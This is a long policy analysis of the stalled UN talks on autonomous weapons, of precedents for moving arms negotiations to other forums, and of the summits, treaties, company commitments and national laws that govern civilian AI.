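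The coalition has also worked through the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Austria led the Assembly's first resolution on these weapons, which passed in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4. The United States voted for it, and Russia and India voted against. The resolution asked the Secretary-General for a report, which repeated a call for a treaty by 2026. A second resolution, adopted in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, set up two days of consultations in New York in May 2025. Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), a policy brief that urged governments to attend, explains that the meetings would cover subjects that had received less attention in Geneva, such as human rights, ethics and security. The consultations also let the more than 60 UN members that have never joined the CCW take part.

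The Assembly's votes have so far put pressure on the CCW without replacing it. The October 2026 resolution, which received 163 votes, called on the CCW to negotiate, and the CCW declined three weeks later.

Regional meetings served some of the same purposes on a smaller scale. More than 30 Latin American and Caribbean governments called for a binding instrument at Belén, Costa Rica, in February 2023. Caribbean states made a similar declaration that September, as did West African states at Freetown in April 2024. Such meetings let a small foreign ministry with no disarmament specialist in Geneva take a position along with its neighbours. The Freetown meeting plausibly encouraged the African states that joined the call for negotiations in March 2026, though this is hard to show.

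Polls are a weaker tool than campaigners suggest. Ipsos surveys commissioned by campaigners found majorities against lethal autonomous weapons. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI, which differed in whether they were lethal and how much a human decided. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country, but people were otherwise fairly comfortable with military AI. The best predictor of support was whether they thought AI in general was beneficial, followed by how hawkish they were. Principled opposition to machines killing people mattered mainly for fully autonomous lethal force. So there is public backing for a ban on weapons that kill without human control, but much less sign of it for broad limits on military AI.

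### What thirteen years cost, and what they gave

The campaign's total spending is hard to add up, because the coalition has more than 250 member organisations and they pay for much of the work from their own budgets. It is easier to compare roughly how long campaigns have taken. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines had its treaty five years after it started, and the Cluster Munition Coalition took about as long. Campaigners on autonomous weapons have paid for flights and Geneva hotels for more than twice that time, which is harder for an organisation in Nairobi or Bogotá than for one in London.

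The talks have spent much of their time on procedure. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022), written with Harvard's human rights clinic, describes a five-day session in March 2022 at which Russia refused to adopt the agenda because its officials could not travel to Geneva. The group lost two days to the dispute and spent the other three in closed informal meetings. That July, Russia and India interrupted a campaigner who was commenting on the draft report, arguing that only states could do so. Austria, the United States and many others objected, and the chair let the speaker continue. But in September 2026, after more than ten years of learning the subject, the campaigners were outside the room when diplomats removed the parts the campaigners cared about.

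The coalition lowered its demands once, in 2019, and that change seems to have come as much from learning as from fatigue. The later concessions were smaller and harder to defend. In September 2026, Human Rights Watch called the expert group's report a "sufficient foundation for launching negotiations" in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), though it regretted what had been removed on the final night. Four years earlier it had titled a chapter of its report "Why the CCW Has Run Its Course". A campaigner could fairly reply that circumstances had changed, since by 2026 there was a draft with majority support. Still, Human Rights Watch had once told governments to leave and was now telling them that the next CCW conference was decisive, which made it harder to call for an exit right after that conference failed.

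In return, the long process gave the campaign expertise and powerful allies. The ICRC called for new binding rules only in May 2021, eight years into the process. On 23 September 2026, Nigeria, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Mexico and the Philippines sponsored a forum in New York together with the ICRC, the UN human rights office, the Future of Life Institute and The Elders, a group of former leaders. Ministers including Nigeria's defence minister, Christopher Musa, spoke in favour of negotiations. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026), Musa wanted rules that assure states that restraint "will not undermine their legitimate security interests". Defence ministers seldom attend campaign events, but a treaty needs support from some of them because it has to persuade armies.

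### What it means to change forum

Changing forum means moving a negotiation to another body, usually one where no single state can block it. States that do this normally stay in the old body as well. They gain control over who is invited, what the invitation commits participants to, and whether the conference can vote. A treaty binds only the states that join it, so they gain no power over states that stay away.

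Human Rights Watch (2022) says that either a few governments can start their own process or the UN General Assembly can start one by majority vote.

### Landmines, 1996 to 1997

The CCW's original protocol on landmines, from 1980, did not apply to civil wars, where mines were doing much of the harm. Its parties renegotiated it between September 1995 and May 1996, extending it to civil wars and requiring that mines be detectable and that mines laid outside marked and guarded areas self-destruct. By then about 40 governments wanted a total ban, but they could not get one under the consensus rule.

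Canada invited supporters of a ban to Ottawa that October, and 50 governments took part, with others as observers. On the last day the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, asked everyone to come back in December 1997 to sign a treaty that had not yet been negotiated. He had not warned most of the delegations, and some allies were annoyed, but the date did not change. Austria supplied a draft, a small core group of states arranged meetings in Vienna, Bonn and Brussels, and a conference in Oslo finished the text on 18 September 1997.

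The United States joined the Oslo talks late and asked for an exception for Korea and a long delay before the main duties applied. The other delegations refused, and it withdrew. In the CCW, those requests would have either gone into the text or blocked it. The Oslo conference adopted the treaty without a vote, but delegations knew that a two-thirds majority could override a single objection. In December, 122 states signed the treaty.

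### Cluster munitions, 2006 to 2008

In the last days of its 2006 war in Lebanon, Israel fired cluster munitions that left hundreds of thousands of unexploded bomblets behind. At the CCW review conference that November, Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Sweden proposed talks on a binding treaty. About 25 states supported the idea, but the conference told experts to keep discussing how existing law applied to such weapons. The November 2026 mandate takes a similar approach. Four of the six sponsors (Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand) were also among the seven that proposed a protocol on autonomous weapons last October.

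Norway announced on the conference's final day that it would start its own process. In February 2007, 49 governments came to Oslo and 46 of them promised to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008. Further meetings followed in Lima, Vienna and Wellington, and 107 states adopted the text in Dublin on 30 May 2008. Support grew as the talks went on. Japan refused to endorse the Oslo declaration but signed the treaty, and Britain, which had not supported a negotiating mandate in 2006, gave up its last cluster munitions during the Dublin conference.

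The negotiators of the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions made two concessions that matter for autonomous weapons. They let member states fight alongside allies that still use cluster munitions, which kept most NATO countries in the treaty. They also exempted some advanced munitions with fewer than ten bomblets, provided that each bomblet detects and attacks a single target. Such a bomblet is arguably an autonomous weapon by the standard American definition. Humanitarian campaigners and willing governments thus accepted automatic targeting as a safer alternative to other cluster munitions.

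Norway's process also affected the CCW, the forum it had left. In November 2007, nine months after the first Oslo meeting, the CCW's parties agreed to "negotiate" a proposal on cluster munitions. They had refused to use that word a year earlier, and they refused it again for autonomous weapons in 2026. The cluster munitions talks eventually failed, but they show that an outside process can make reluctant states more willing to bargain in the old forum.

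| | Landmines | Cluster munitions | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who started it | Canada | Norway | UN General Assembly |
| From launch to agreed text | 11 months | 15 months | Under 7 months |
| Signed when the treaty opened | 122 states | 94 states | 50 states |
| Main absentees | United States, Russia, China, India, Israel | The same | Every state with nuclear weapons |

### What the absent states did

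Countries outside the landmine treaty changed their behaviour more than sceptics expected. The United States has not made anti-personnel mines since 1997 and, by its own account, used them only once between 1991 and the early 2020s. China stopped exporting them and destroyed most of its stock. Legal trade in the mines almost disappeared. The political scientist Adam Bower concluded in a 2017 book that the treaty had shaped what non-members thought acceptable, even without the great powers. Recorded casualties fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to under 4,000 in 2013.

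The treaty did not cause all of this. Congress had stopped American mine exports in 1992, before the treaty, so the same public campaign may have led to both American restraint and the treaty. Casualties also fall when wars end. And restraint weakened when states felt threatened. India and Pakistan, both non-members, laid long minefields on their border during the crisis of 2001 and 2002. Russia has used mines on a huge scale in Ukraine, and in 2024 the United States sent some to the Ukrainians. Even some members, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all close to Russia, left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. Casualties were above 6,000 again by 2024.

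The ban on cluster munitions followed a similar course with less success. No state is known to have used them after joining the treaty. The United States, which has not joined, set its one per cent limit, and its last manufacturer stopped production in 2016. By then, several member states had forbidden their banks to invest in such companies. But outside the treaty, Syria used cluster munitions throughout its civil war, a Saudi-led coalition used them in Yemen, and Russia and Ukraine have both fired them since 2022.

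In both cases, outsiders seem to have followed the rule when doing so was easy and dropped it when they thought they needed the weapon. Their restraint still prevented a good deal of harm, since most governments in most years are not in a desperate war. But outsiders seem less likely to follow a rule about drones, which most armies now regard as indispensable.

### The General Assembly route

The Assembly has previously adopted treaties that were blocked in forums requiring consensus. In August 1996 India blocked the nuclear test ban treaty in the Conference on Disarmament. Australia took the finished text to New York, and the Assembly adopted it in September by 158 votes to 3. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria stopped a conference from adopting the Arms Trade Treaty, and the Assembly adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3.

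The test ban has never entered into force because several of the 44 named states that must ratify it have not. Yet from 1999 to the end of 2025, only North Korea carried out a nuclear test. This is stronger evidence than the landmine or cluster munition cases that a treaty can influence states it does not bind, although the nuclear powers had also lost most of their need to test.

In both rescues the major producers had helped to write the text, and the Assembly only had to get around one to three holdouts. By contrast, when the Assembly voted 113 to 35 in December 2016 to open negotiations on a treaty banning nuclear weapons, no nuclear-armed state took part in the talks, and none has joined the treaty that resulted in 2017. Every nuclear-armed state has kept its weapons, and several have built more.

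The talks on autonomous weapons currently look more like those on the nuclear ban than those on the test ban, since the main producers object and nobody has a finished treaty. That could change if the expert group produces a detailed instrument by 2028 and one or two governments then object only to the word "protocol". Supporters could then take the text to the UN General Assembly, as Australia did with the test ban. They therefore have good reason to work hard on the drafting in 2027 and 2028, even if they expect Russia to block the result.

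Meanwhile, the number of forums is growing. In *AI in the Military Domain*, Vestner and Cleobury (2026) describe another, the UN discussions on military AI in general. This gives small states more chances to speak but also more meetings to staff.

### Evidence from trade and climate talks

The weapons treaties are too few for statistical analysis, but states have changed forum more often in other fields, of which trade is the best studied. The world trade system rests on treating all members alike, yet its members kept signing preferential agreements with a few partners. Mansfield and Reinhardt (2003), in *Multilateral Determinants of Regionalism*, argued that governments do this to gain leverage inside the multilateral system. Their tests supported this. Countries were more likely to join such agreements while a multilateral round was under way, as the system's membership grew, and after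 taking part in formal trade disputes, especially if they lost.

On this view, a deal outside the forum is part of the bargaining inside it, which is roughly what happened in the CCW in 2007. But a round can be under way without being stalled, so the result doesn't show that deadlock makes states leave. The number of regional pacts in force rose from 37 in the mid-1990s to 230 by the end of 2008. That increase began just after the Uruguay Round had succeeded, and economists have found that the countries that cut tariffs most in that round were the keenest on regional deals afterwards.

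Trade pacts also put more pressure on outsiders to join than weapons treaties do, because a country outside a regional pact loses sales to competitors inside it. A weapons treaty negotiated outside the forum can make staying out more attractive, since a country that doesn't join keeps its weapons while its rivals give theirs up. Pressure to join such a treaty has to come from reputation, allies and suppliers, and these are weaker than lost exports.

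Climate politics is less encouraging for treaty supporters. In *Participation and cooperation in global climate governance*, Rowan (2019) collected data on more than 60 institutions that states created to deal with climate change outside the main UN talks. Their number grew steadily from the early 2000s, when those talks were stalling. Most have far fewer members than the big treaties.

Rowan argues that two opposite kinds of dissatisfied state built and joined these bodies. Some wanted faster progress and joined bodies that help members cut emissions. Others feared that the UN talks would one day produce costly duties, so they joined bodies that offered another place to negotiate, which weakened the main effort. To test this, he used a statistical method designed for exams, which estimates a student's ability from which questions the student gets right. He used it to estimate each state's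 preferences from which institutions it had joined. The estimates were linked to how dissatisfied states were and to how ambitious their targets were under the 2015 Paris Agreement.

The result is a correlation. Ambitious countries probably joined ambitious clubs because they were already ambitious, so it doesn't prove that the clubs made anyone cut more. But it does warn that reluctant states can change forum too. In February 2023 the governments at Belén called for a treaty, and in the same month the United States launched its non-binding declaration on military AI. Both were moves away from Geneva, and they pulled in different directions. (Some governments have since supported both.)

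### The case for leaving, step by step

Human Rights Watch (2021) was listing possible forums outside the CCW before the review conference of that December had even failed. Its fuller argument, published the next year, depends on five claims:

1. The CCW will not adopt a binding rule while major military powers object.
2. Enough states would come to talks held elsewhere.
3. Those talks would produce a stronger treaty, and sooner.
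4. The treaty would change what armies do, including some outside it.
5. The gains would outweigh what is lost by moving.

The record since 2022 supports the claim about the CCW. Human Rights Watch blamed the deadlock on the lack of a common purpose, the need for consensus, the absence of deadlines, and attempts to exclude civil society. Only the deadline problem has eased, since the expert group must now report in 2028. Supporters could still use their majority to call a negotiating conference inside the Convention, but the conference would have to agree on its own rules, and the objectors would again press for consensus.

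Whether enough states would come is much less certain. Several governments, including Britain, Japan and South Africa, want to stay in the CCW, and in November most supporters accepted a weak text there. A dozen states backed the one-year deadline, compared with about 25 that wanted a cluster munitions treaty in 2006. But those 25 became 46 within three months, once Norway had issued an invitation, and governments rarely choose to leave a forum before someone offers them another.

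Speed is the best-supported part of the argument. Both independent processes took little more than a year, which Human Rights Watch attributes to a shared purpose, voting, firm deadlines and openness to survivors and experts. But those negotiators were banning physical objects that an inspector can examine. Most proposals on autonomous weapons regulate how much a person decides, and the same drone may be lawful with one software setting and unlawful with another. Even delegates who all want a treaty could disagree for a long time about how much a person must decide. They would at least start with the characterisation agreed in September and the chair's earlier drafts, which contain the safeguards that the Americans and Russians removed.

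### If the main producers stay out

Opponents of leaving the blocked forum mostly object to the fourth claim. The United States, Russia, China and Israel make many of the most advanced autonomous weapons, and a treaty without them would mainly restrain countries like Austria and New Zealand, which were not going to launch drone swarms anyway.

Human Rights Watch (2022) replied, in a statement to the CCW's annual meeting, that a treaty would help by "stigmatizing the removal of human control", and that every further year of talks in Geneva gives manufacturers time to perfect and sell the technology. The evidence from landmines gives some support to the point about stigma, but it also suggests two reasons why stigma would work less well here. First, mines had limited military value, as a panel of military experts convened by the ICRC in 1996 said, and few officers would say that about autonomous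 drones today. Second, stigma depends on people being able to recognise when the weapon has been used, which is harder with autonomous drones than with mines. On video, a drone that chose its own target looks the same as one that a pilot steered. Investigators can sometimes tell the difference from the wreckage, but seldom quickly.

Supporters of a treaty outside the CCW have stronger arguments than stigma. The treaty would bind any of the producers' customers, suppliers and allies that joined. German factories make parts and whole weapons, for example, and a German government that joined would have to apply the rules to them. Some outsiders may also join later, as China and France did in 1992 after staying out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. The treaty should also be compared with what the CCW can deliver, which for now is an instrument of unknown legal status in 2028. If the United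 States and Russia would never have accepted a binding treaty, nothing is lost by leaving them out.

That last reply is correct but incomplete, because it leaves out the countries in between. Poland and Finland left the mine ban because Russia was not in it. Frontline states would probably avoid a strict treaty on autonomous weapons for the same reason, or insist on exceptions covering most of their drones. A treaty limited to weapons that seek out and attack people without supervision would restrict them less and would cover what the public objects to most. A few dozen states with modest armies and a handful of large European states could plausibly join such a treaty.

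The fifth claim, about the drawbacks of moving to another forum, matters less than it seems because states can take part in both, as they did with the Oslo process and the CCW from 2007 to 2008. A move would still take up diplomats' time and lose the goodwill of governments that want to give the new mandate a chance.

### Since 21 November 2026

By early December, nobody had publicly offered to host a new process, and the suggestions of one came mostly from outside governments. On the day the conference ended, Løvold wrote that states serious about AI weapons would have to pursue rules "elsewhere", and quoted the political theorist Elke Schwarz as saying that the outcome "calls into question the viability of the current negotiating framework". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called the outcome "an empty agreement". The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate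 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), a Reuters report, mentions observers and former military officials who think states should be ready to consider a process outside the current UN framework.

The two organisations best placed to lead a campaign for leaving the forum were more cautious. In *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP report carried by The New Indian Express, Stop Killer Robots criticised a "watered-down mandate" and Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch called the result "disappointing", but neither is quoted as telling states to leave. They may be waiting for a government to move first, since Axworthy and the Norwegians, not campaigners, invited states to the earlier treaty talks held outside a blocked forum.

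Austria is the state most likely to start talks outside the CCW. Its foreign minister, Beate Meinl-Reisinger, said at the New York forum in September that it "stands ready to work with all states willing to move from deliberation to negotiation", which would cover such talks without committing Austria to them. But if Austria invited states to negotiate in 2027, opponents would have the obvious objection that the expert group has a two-year mandate and deserves the chance to finish. Canada faced no such mandate in 1996, because the CCW had already finished its work on mines, and Norway was able to ignore a much vaguer one in 2006.

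The General Assembly's disarmament committee next meets in October 2027. If the Assembly voted that year to open negotiations, a conference could meet in 2028, the year the expert group has to report. Russia and the United States would then have to decide whether a protocol they could influence in Geneva was better than a treaty written without them in New York. The United States faced a similar choice in 2007 and chose Geneva.

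## Waiting for international rules on civilian AI

Governments and companies waiting on the weapons talks know which decision they are waiting for and when it is next due. There is no such date for civilian AI, because no body open to all states has a mandate to negotiate a treaty on it. Since 2023 governments have created summits, a code of conduct, a UN forum and one treaty, drafted by a European organisation. Most of these have no power to make binding rules, so they can't stall the way the weapons talks did. But governments could still delay their own laws while they wait for international rules, and companies could offer promises in place of laws.

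### What each process can decide

| Process | The most it can produce | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| AI summits | A declaration that governments may sign, and company pledges | Geneva, June 2027 |
| G7 Hiroshima process | A code that companies may follow and report on | More company reports |
| UN Global Dialogue | A summary and, in 2027, "common understandings" | New York, May 2027 |
| UN scientific panel | A yearly report without policy prescriptions | A report for the New York session |
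| Council of Europe convention | Legal duties for those that ratify it | Four more ratifications |

The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of the most powerful AI models. A summit has no membership or rules of procedure. The host drafts a text and each government decides whether to endorse it. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries signed the text, but the United States and Britain refused. According to *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026), the subject had by then changed from "safety" to "action", and many who attended thought the meeting was closer to a trade show than a forum for managing AI.

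The United States rejoined the summit declarations at New Delhi in February 2026. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that 86countries, including the United States and China, backed the declaration. In the same week, TIME reported, the White House official Michael Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The two positions are compatible because the declaration committed its signatories to so little. A draft published by the Council of the European Union (2026) referred to "voluntary and non-binding guidelines and principles".

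Switzerland's president, Guy Parmelin, wants the 2027 AI summit in Geneva to focus on international law and commonly accepted global rules, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. A host can do more than its guests expect, as Canada did in 1996 when it turned a meeting on landmines into a treaty process. But about 50 governments already wanted a landmine ban, and no comparable group exists for civilian AI.

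The G7 countries published their Hiroshima code of conduct in October 2023. It lists eleven actions for companies that develop advanced AI, such as testing models before release and reporting on their limits. Since 2025 companies have been able to report on how they follow the code to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The G7 updated the reporting framework in May 2026, but a month later its leaders did not mention the Hiroshima process in their summit texts, as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) note in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

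The UN created its dialogue and panel in August 2025, without a vote. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) limits both to non-military AI. The dialogue meets for up to two days a year, and its two co-chairs write a summary. The co-chairs of the 2027 session must also consult governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas", which will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 set of UN commitments on technology. This is roughly the stage the CCW had reached on autonomous weapons in 2013, when its parties agreed to hold an expert discussion.

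Delegations from 163 countries attended the first session of the UN's AI governance dialogue in July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", according to the summary, as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). In the consultations before the session, governments were the only group to rank building countries' capacity to use AI first, while most other groups put safety first. Many of the governments attending were therefore waiting more for access to AI than for limits on it. The UN General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, and may decide the future of the dialogue and the UN's scientific panel on AI at the Global Digital Compact's review in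 September 2027.

The 40 scientists on the UN panel are not allowed to prescribe policy, and its co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, declined to recommend any in their first report because that would politicise the evidence. The report does describe waiting as risky, because by the time the evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act (Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026)).

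### A binding treaty that is not yet in force

In September 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened for signature the first binding international treaty on AI. The convention commits its parties to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, to report on what they have done and to set up independent oversight.

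As of 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories to the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so at least three of the next four must come from the 15 member states that have signed, which include Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. If four governments ratified in December 2026, the convention would enter into force in April 2027.

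The Council of Europe's AI convention is binding, but its coverage of companies is limited. Every party must apply it to its public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, each party chooses between applying the convention's obligations and taking "other appropriate measures" (Council of Europe, 2024). A party must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may change it at any time. Only three signatories have made a declaration.

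- **The EU** will apply the obligations to companies through its AI Act.
- **Norway** will apply them to companies directly.
- **Ukraine** will take "other appropriate measures".

The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly urged members to apply the convention fully to companies when they ratify it, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*. The United States, home to most of the leading AI developers, signed the convention under President Biden but has not ratified it or said how it would deal with companies.

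The treaty also leaves out national defence, lets parties exempt national security work, and mostly excludes research on systems not yet released. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) argues that the treaty is unclear about whom it covers, which undermines legal certainty. The United States would probably not have signed a treaty that imposed a uniform duty on companies, which is an argument for the flexibility, but two years later its signature has not led to much. China took no part in the drafting, so it cannot join until the treaty is in force and all its parties agree to invite it.

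This treaty is waiting on governments that helped write it but have not finished ratifying it, and no state is blocking it. Two years is not an unusual time for ratification. Slow ratification attracts far less attention than a failed conference, but it leaves companies without international duties just as a failed conference does.

### What companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. The signatories promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, stating what level of severe risk they would consider intolerable and how they would keep their models below it. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep it below that level, which on paper goes further than most laws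 passed since.

Twelve of the twenty had published a framework by the end of 2025. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored those twelve against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored only 52%. SaferAI campaigns for stricter risk management, so its scoring may be harsh. But it also found that companies generally did not specify when they would pause development, which leaves their promise to stop with little content.

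Publishing a framework does not ensure that a company follows it. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 without the usual safety documentation, which came weeks later, and 60 British parliamentarians accused it of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them. The commitments do not name anyone who could settle the dispute. xAI published a draft framework before the deadline, missed its own date for the final version and finished it in August 2025.

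Two companies have since made their limits depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's revised framework of April 2025 lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities, but withdrew that unilateral promise in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said such promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and the company added that government action on AI safety had been slow. The link between a missing public rule and a weaker private one is much more direct here than when OpenAI and Google loosened their military limits, because neither company mentioned the Geneva talks then. However, the rule Anthropic lacked was mainly an American law rather than a treaty.

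The summits' requests to companies also became easier to meet. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’* reports that companies in New Delhi agreed to help "generate evidence that supports policymaking" by studying how people use AI. TIME found no overt mention of earlier summits' efforts to coordinate governments on risk. In the models of voluntary agreements, terms weaken in this way as the threat of a law recedes. But India, the host, also wanted a summit about AI's benefits for poorer countries.

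### Do governments cite the missing agreement?

Some governments come close to waiting for international rules. Canada's proposed AI law died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. That June the minister for AI, Evan Solomon, said that the United States and China did not want to accept constraints, and that Canadian regulation would have to come in steps. Britain's Labour government promised in July 2024 to legislate on the most powerful models, but postponed the bill in early 2025, reportedly to stay aligned with the new American administration, and had not introduced one by the end of that year. Both governments were waiting to see what the United States would tolerate rather than waiting for a treaty.

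Rishi Sunak, an earlier British prime minister, gave a different reason for waiting days before he hosted the Bletchley summit. He said Britain would "not rush to regulate" because it was hard to write sensible laws for something people did not yet understand. The UN panel's warning about late evidence is an objection to this reasoning. Sunak did not say that Britain needed other countries to act first, and he used the summit to build knowledge through a new safety institute.

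American officials cite competition with China. Asked in 2025 about pausing AI development, Vice President JD Vance wondered whether China would pause too, and whether Americans would otherwise end up dependent on Chinese AI. In December 2025 President Trump ordered his officials to challenge state AI laws and to draft a federal framework that would override many of them, saying that American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". A government could make Vance's argument in good faith and then seek an agreement with China to remove the problem. The Trump administration rejects global governance in principle, so the lack of an agreement can't be its real reason for not legislating.

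The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than two years before the Bletchley summit, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. Its bans on certain uses applied from February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models from August 2025. The rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due in August 2026. In July 2025, after dozens of European companies asked for a two-year delay, a Commission spokesman said that there was "no stop the clock", but in November the Commission proposed a delay. The EU finalised the change in summer 2026 and deferred the high-risk rules by 16 months, to December 2027, while the Act's transparency rules took effect on 2 August 2026, as Tanner and colleagues report.

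The Commission blamed the deferral on technical standards that were not ready. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister who advised it on competitiveness, had wanted a pause "until we better understand the drawbacks". American criticism may have added pressure, but European firms were also asking for a delay. The Commission did not justify the delay by the lack of an international agreement. The deferral did affect the one binding treaty, because the EU has promised to apply it to companies through this Act.

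A company that had already spent 10 on meeting the August 2026 date lost only about 1.2 from the delay, at a discount rate of 10%. The delay probably affects expectations more, since companies may now assume that the date could move again.

China also regulated before any international text existed. Its rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, two months before it presented its own Global AI Governance Initiative. Rules on labelling AI-made content followed in September 2025. China has been slower with a comprehensive law. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not in 2025, and no such law had appeared by late 2026. The usual explanation is that Beijing wants to leave its industry room to grow. China has not delayed its domestic rules to wait for the World AI Cooperation Organization it is setting up, whose founding agreement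 29 countries signed in July 2026.

South Korea adopted a general AI law in December 2024, seven months after hosting the Seoul AI summit, and the law took effect in January 2026. California passed a law on the most powerful AI models in September 2025. Anthropic endorsed the California bill, writing that advances in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington", so it treated the lack of a federal rule as a reason for the state to legislate.

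A US Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers to submit advanced models for government evaluation before release. By late 2026, Congress had not passed it or any other general law on such models.

Governments sometimes justify postponing a law by citing other countries, but nearly always a competitor or a powerful ally. A treaty would weaken that excuse only if it bound the United States and China.

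### Are promises offered instead of laws?

This claim has better evidence. In November 2023, less than three weeks after the G7 published its code, G7 members France, Germany and Italy tried to keep binding rules for general-purpose models out of the EU's AI Act. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead, and tied those codes to the principles of the Hiroshima process. The agreement reached on the Act that December still included binding duties for such models, though lighter ones than the European Parliament had wanted.

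OpenAI made a similar proposal in the United States. In March 2025 it asked the government for a voluntary partnership with developers that would also shield them from state laws. That August it asked California to treat companies as compliant with state requirements if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The request is partly defensible, because a company that has already passed a federal test gains little from a second one. But a company can leave a voluntary agreement at any time, and the state would then have waived its own requirements without keeping the protections it accepted in their place.

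The federal government has since adopted the voluntary model. An executive order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to new frontier models before release, and expressly rules out mandatory licensing, according to Tanner and colleagues. Chesterman notes that the benchmarking under this arrangement is classified, so outsiders will find it hard to judge whether the arrangement works. He also finds that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory but oppose specific proposals.

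In California and the EU, however, the Seoul promises helped to produce laws. California's act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for a similar document from developers of the riskiest models. Legislators could demand these frameworks partly because companies had shown that they could write them. In the survey experiments on environmental programmes, by contrast, voluntary action reduced the demand for strict rules.

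The promises may still have limited how far the laws go. California lets each company write its own framework and legally requires the company to follow it, however vague it is. This is better than a promise the company can delete, as Google did with its weapons pledge, but it mainly holds companies to commitments they were already willing to make.

### Where the comparison with weapons fails

No state can veto civilian AI rules the way Russia can in the CCW. When the United States refused to sign in Paris, other states signed anyway. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the members of the scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. But states have also not agreed on a mandate to negotiate civilian AI rules, so a state that wants none has nothing to block and takes no blame. Governments will have to agree on the "common understandings" due in 2027,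 as they did on the Global Digital Compact in 2024, and the drafters could easily end up arguing over verbs, as delegates in the weapons talks did.

National law also achieves more by itself for civilian AI than for weapons. If Brazil regulates AI in hiring, Brazilians benefit whatever India does, whereas a country that limits its own autonomous weapons mainly protects foreigners. Countries therefore have little reason to postpone most civilian rules until others act. They have more reason to wait on rules for the most powerful models, the subject of Britain's missing bill, because a dangerous system developed in one country can cause damage everywhere, and strict rules in one country may only move the work elsewhere.

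The EU's AI Act also applies to companies based elsewhere if they sell AI systems in the EU. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the EU's code of practice in 2025, while Meta refused and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Even Meta must obey the Act if it wants European customers, whereas no group of states has comparable power over the Russian or American army. An AI company in California or Seoul planning for future rules therefore has more reason to follow EU decisions than UN talks. When the EU moved its date to December 2027, companies outside Europe gained the same 16 months.

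## Does a stalled process delay a binding rule or take its place?

Judging how a long negotiation affects a binding rule requires comparing what happens with the talks to what would have happened without them.

| Effect of the talks | What states would have adopted without them | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Much the same rule, but earlier | A rule arrives on terms that states could have agreed years before |
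| Substitution | A rule, where there is now none | Governments cite the talks as a reason to do less, and pressure falls after each new mandate |
| Preparation | The rule later, or not at all | A treaty reuses text and alliances that came from the talks and that outside events do not explain |
| No effect | The same thing at the same time | The blocking states' reasons would apply in any forum |

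ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes two reactions from the end of the November conference. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, called the outcome "pushing the can down the road for two more years", which implies that a treaty is still coming. Max Tegmark said that states had agreed it was "sufficient to just talk about the issue", which is closer to saying that talks have taken a treaty's place. Nobody can yet tell who is right, because thirteen years of meetings without a treaty could mean that one is late or that it will never come. The evidence therefore has to come from how the talks affect the governments that take part.

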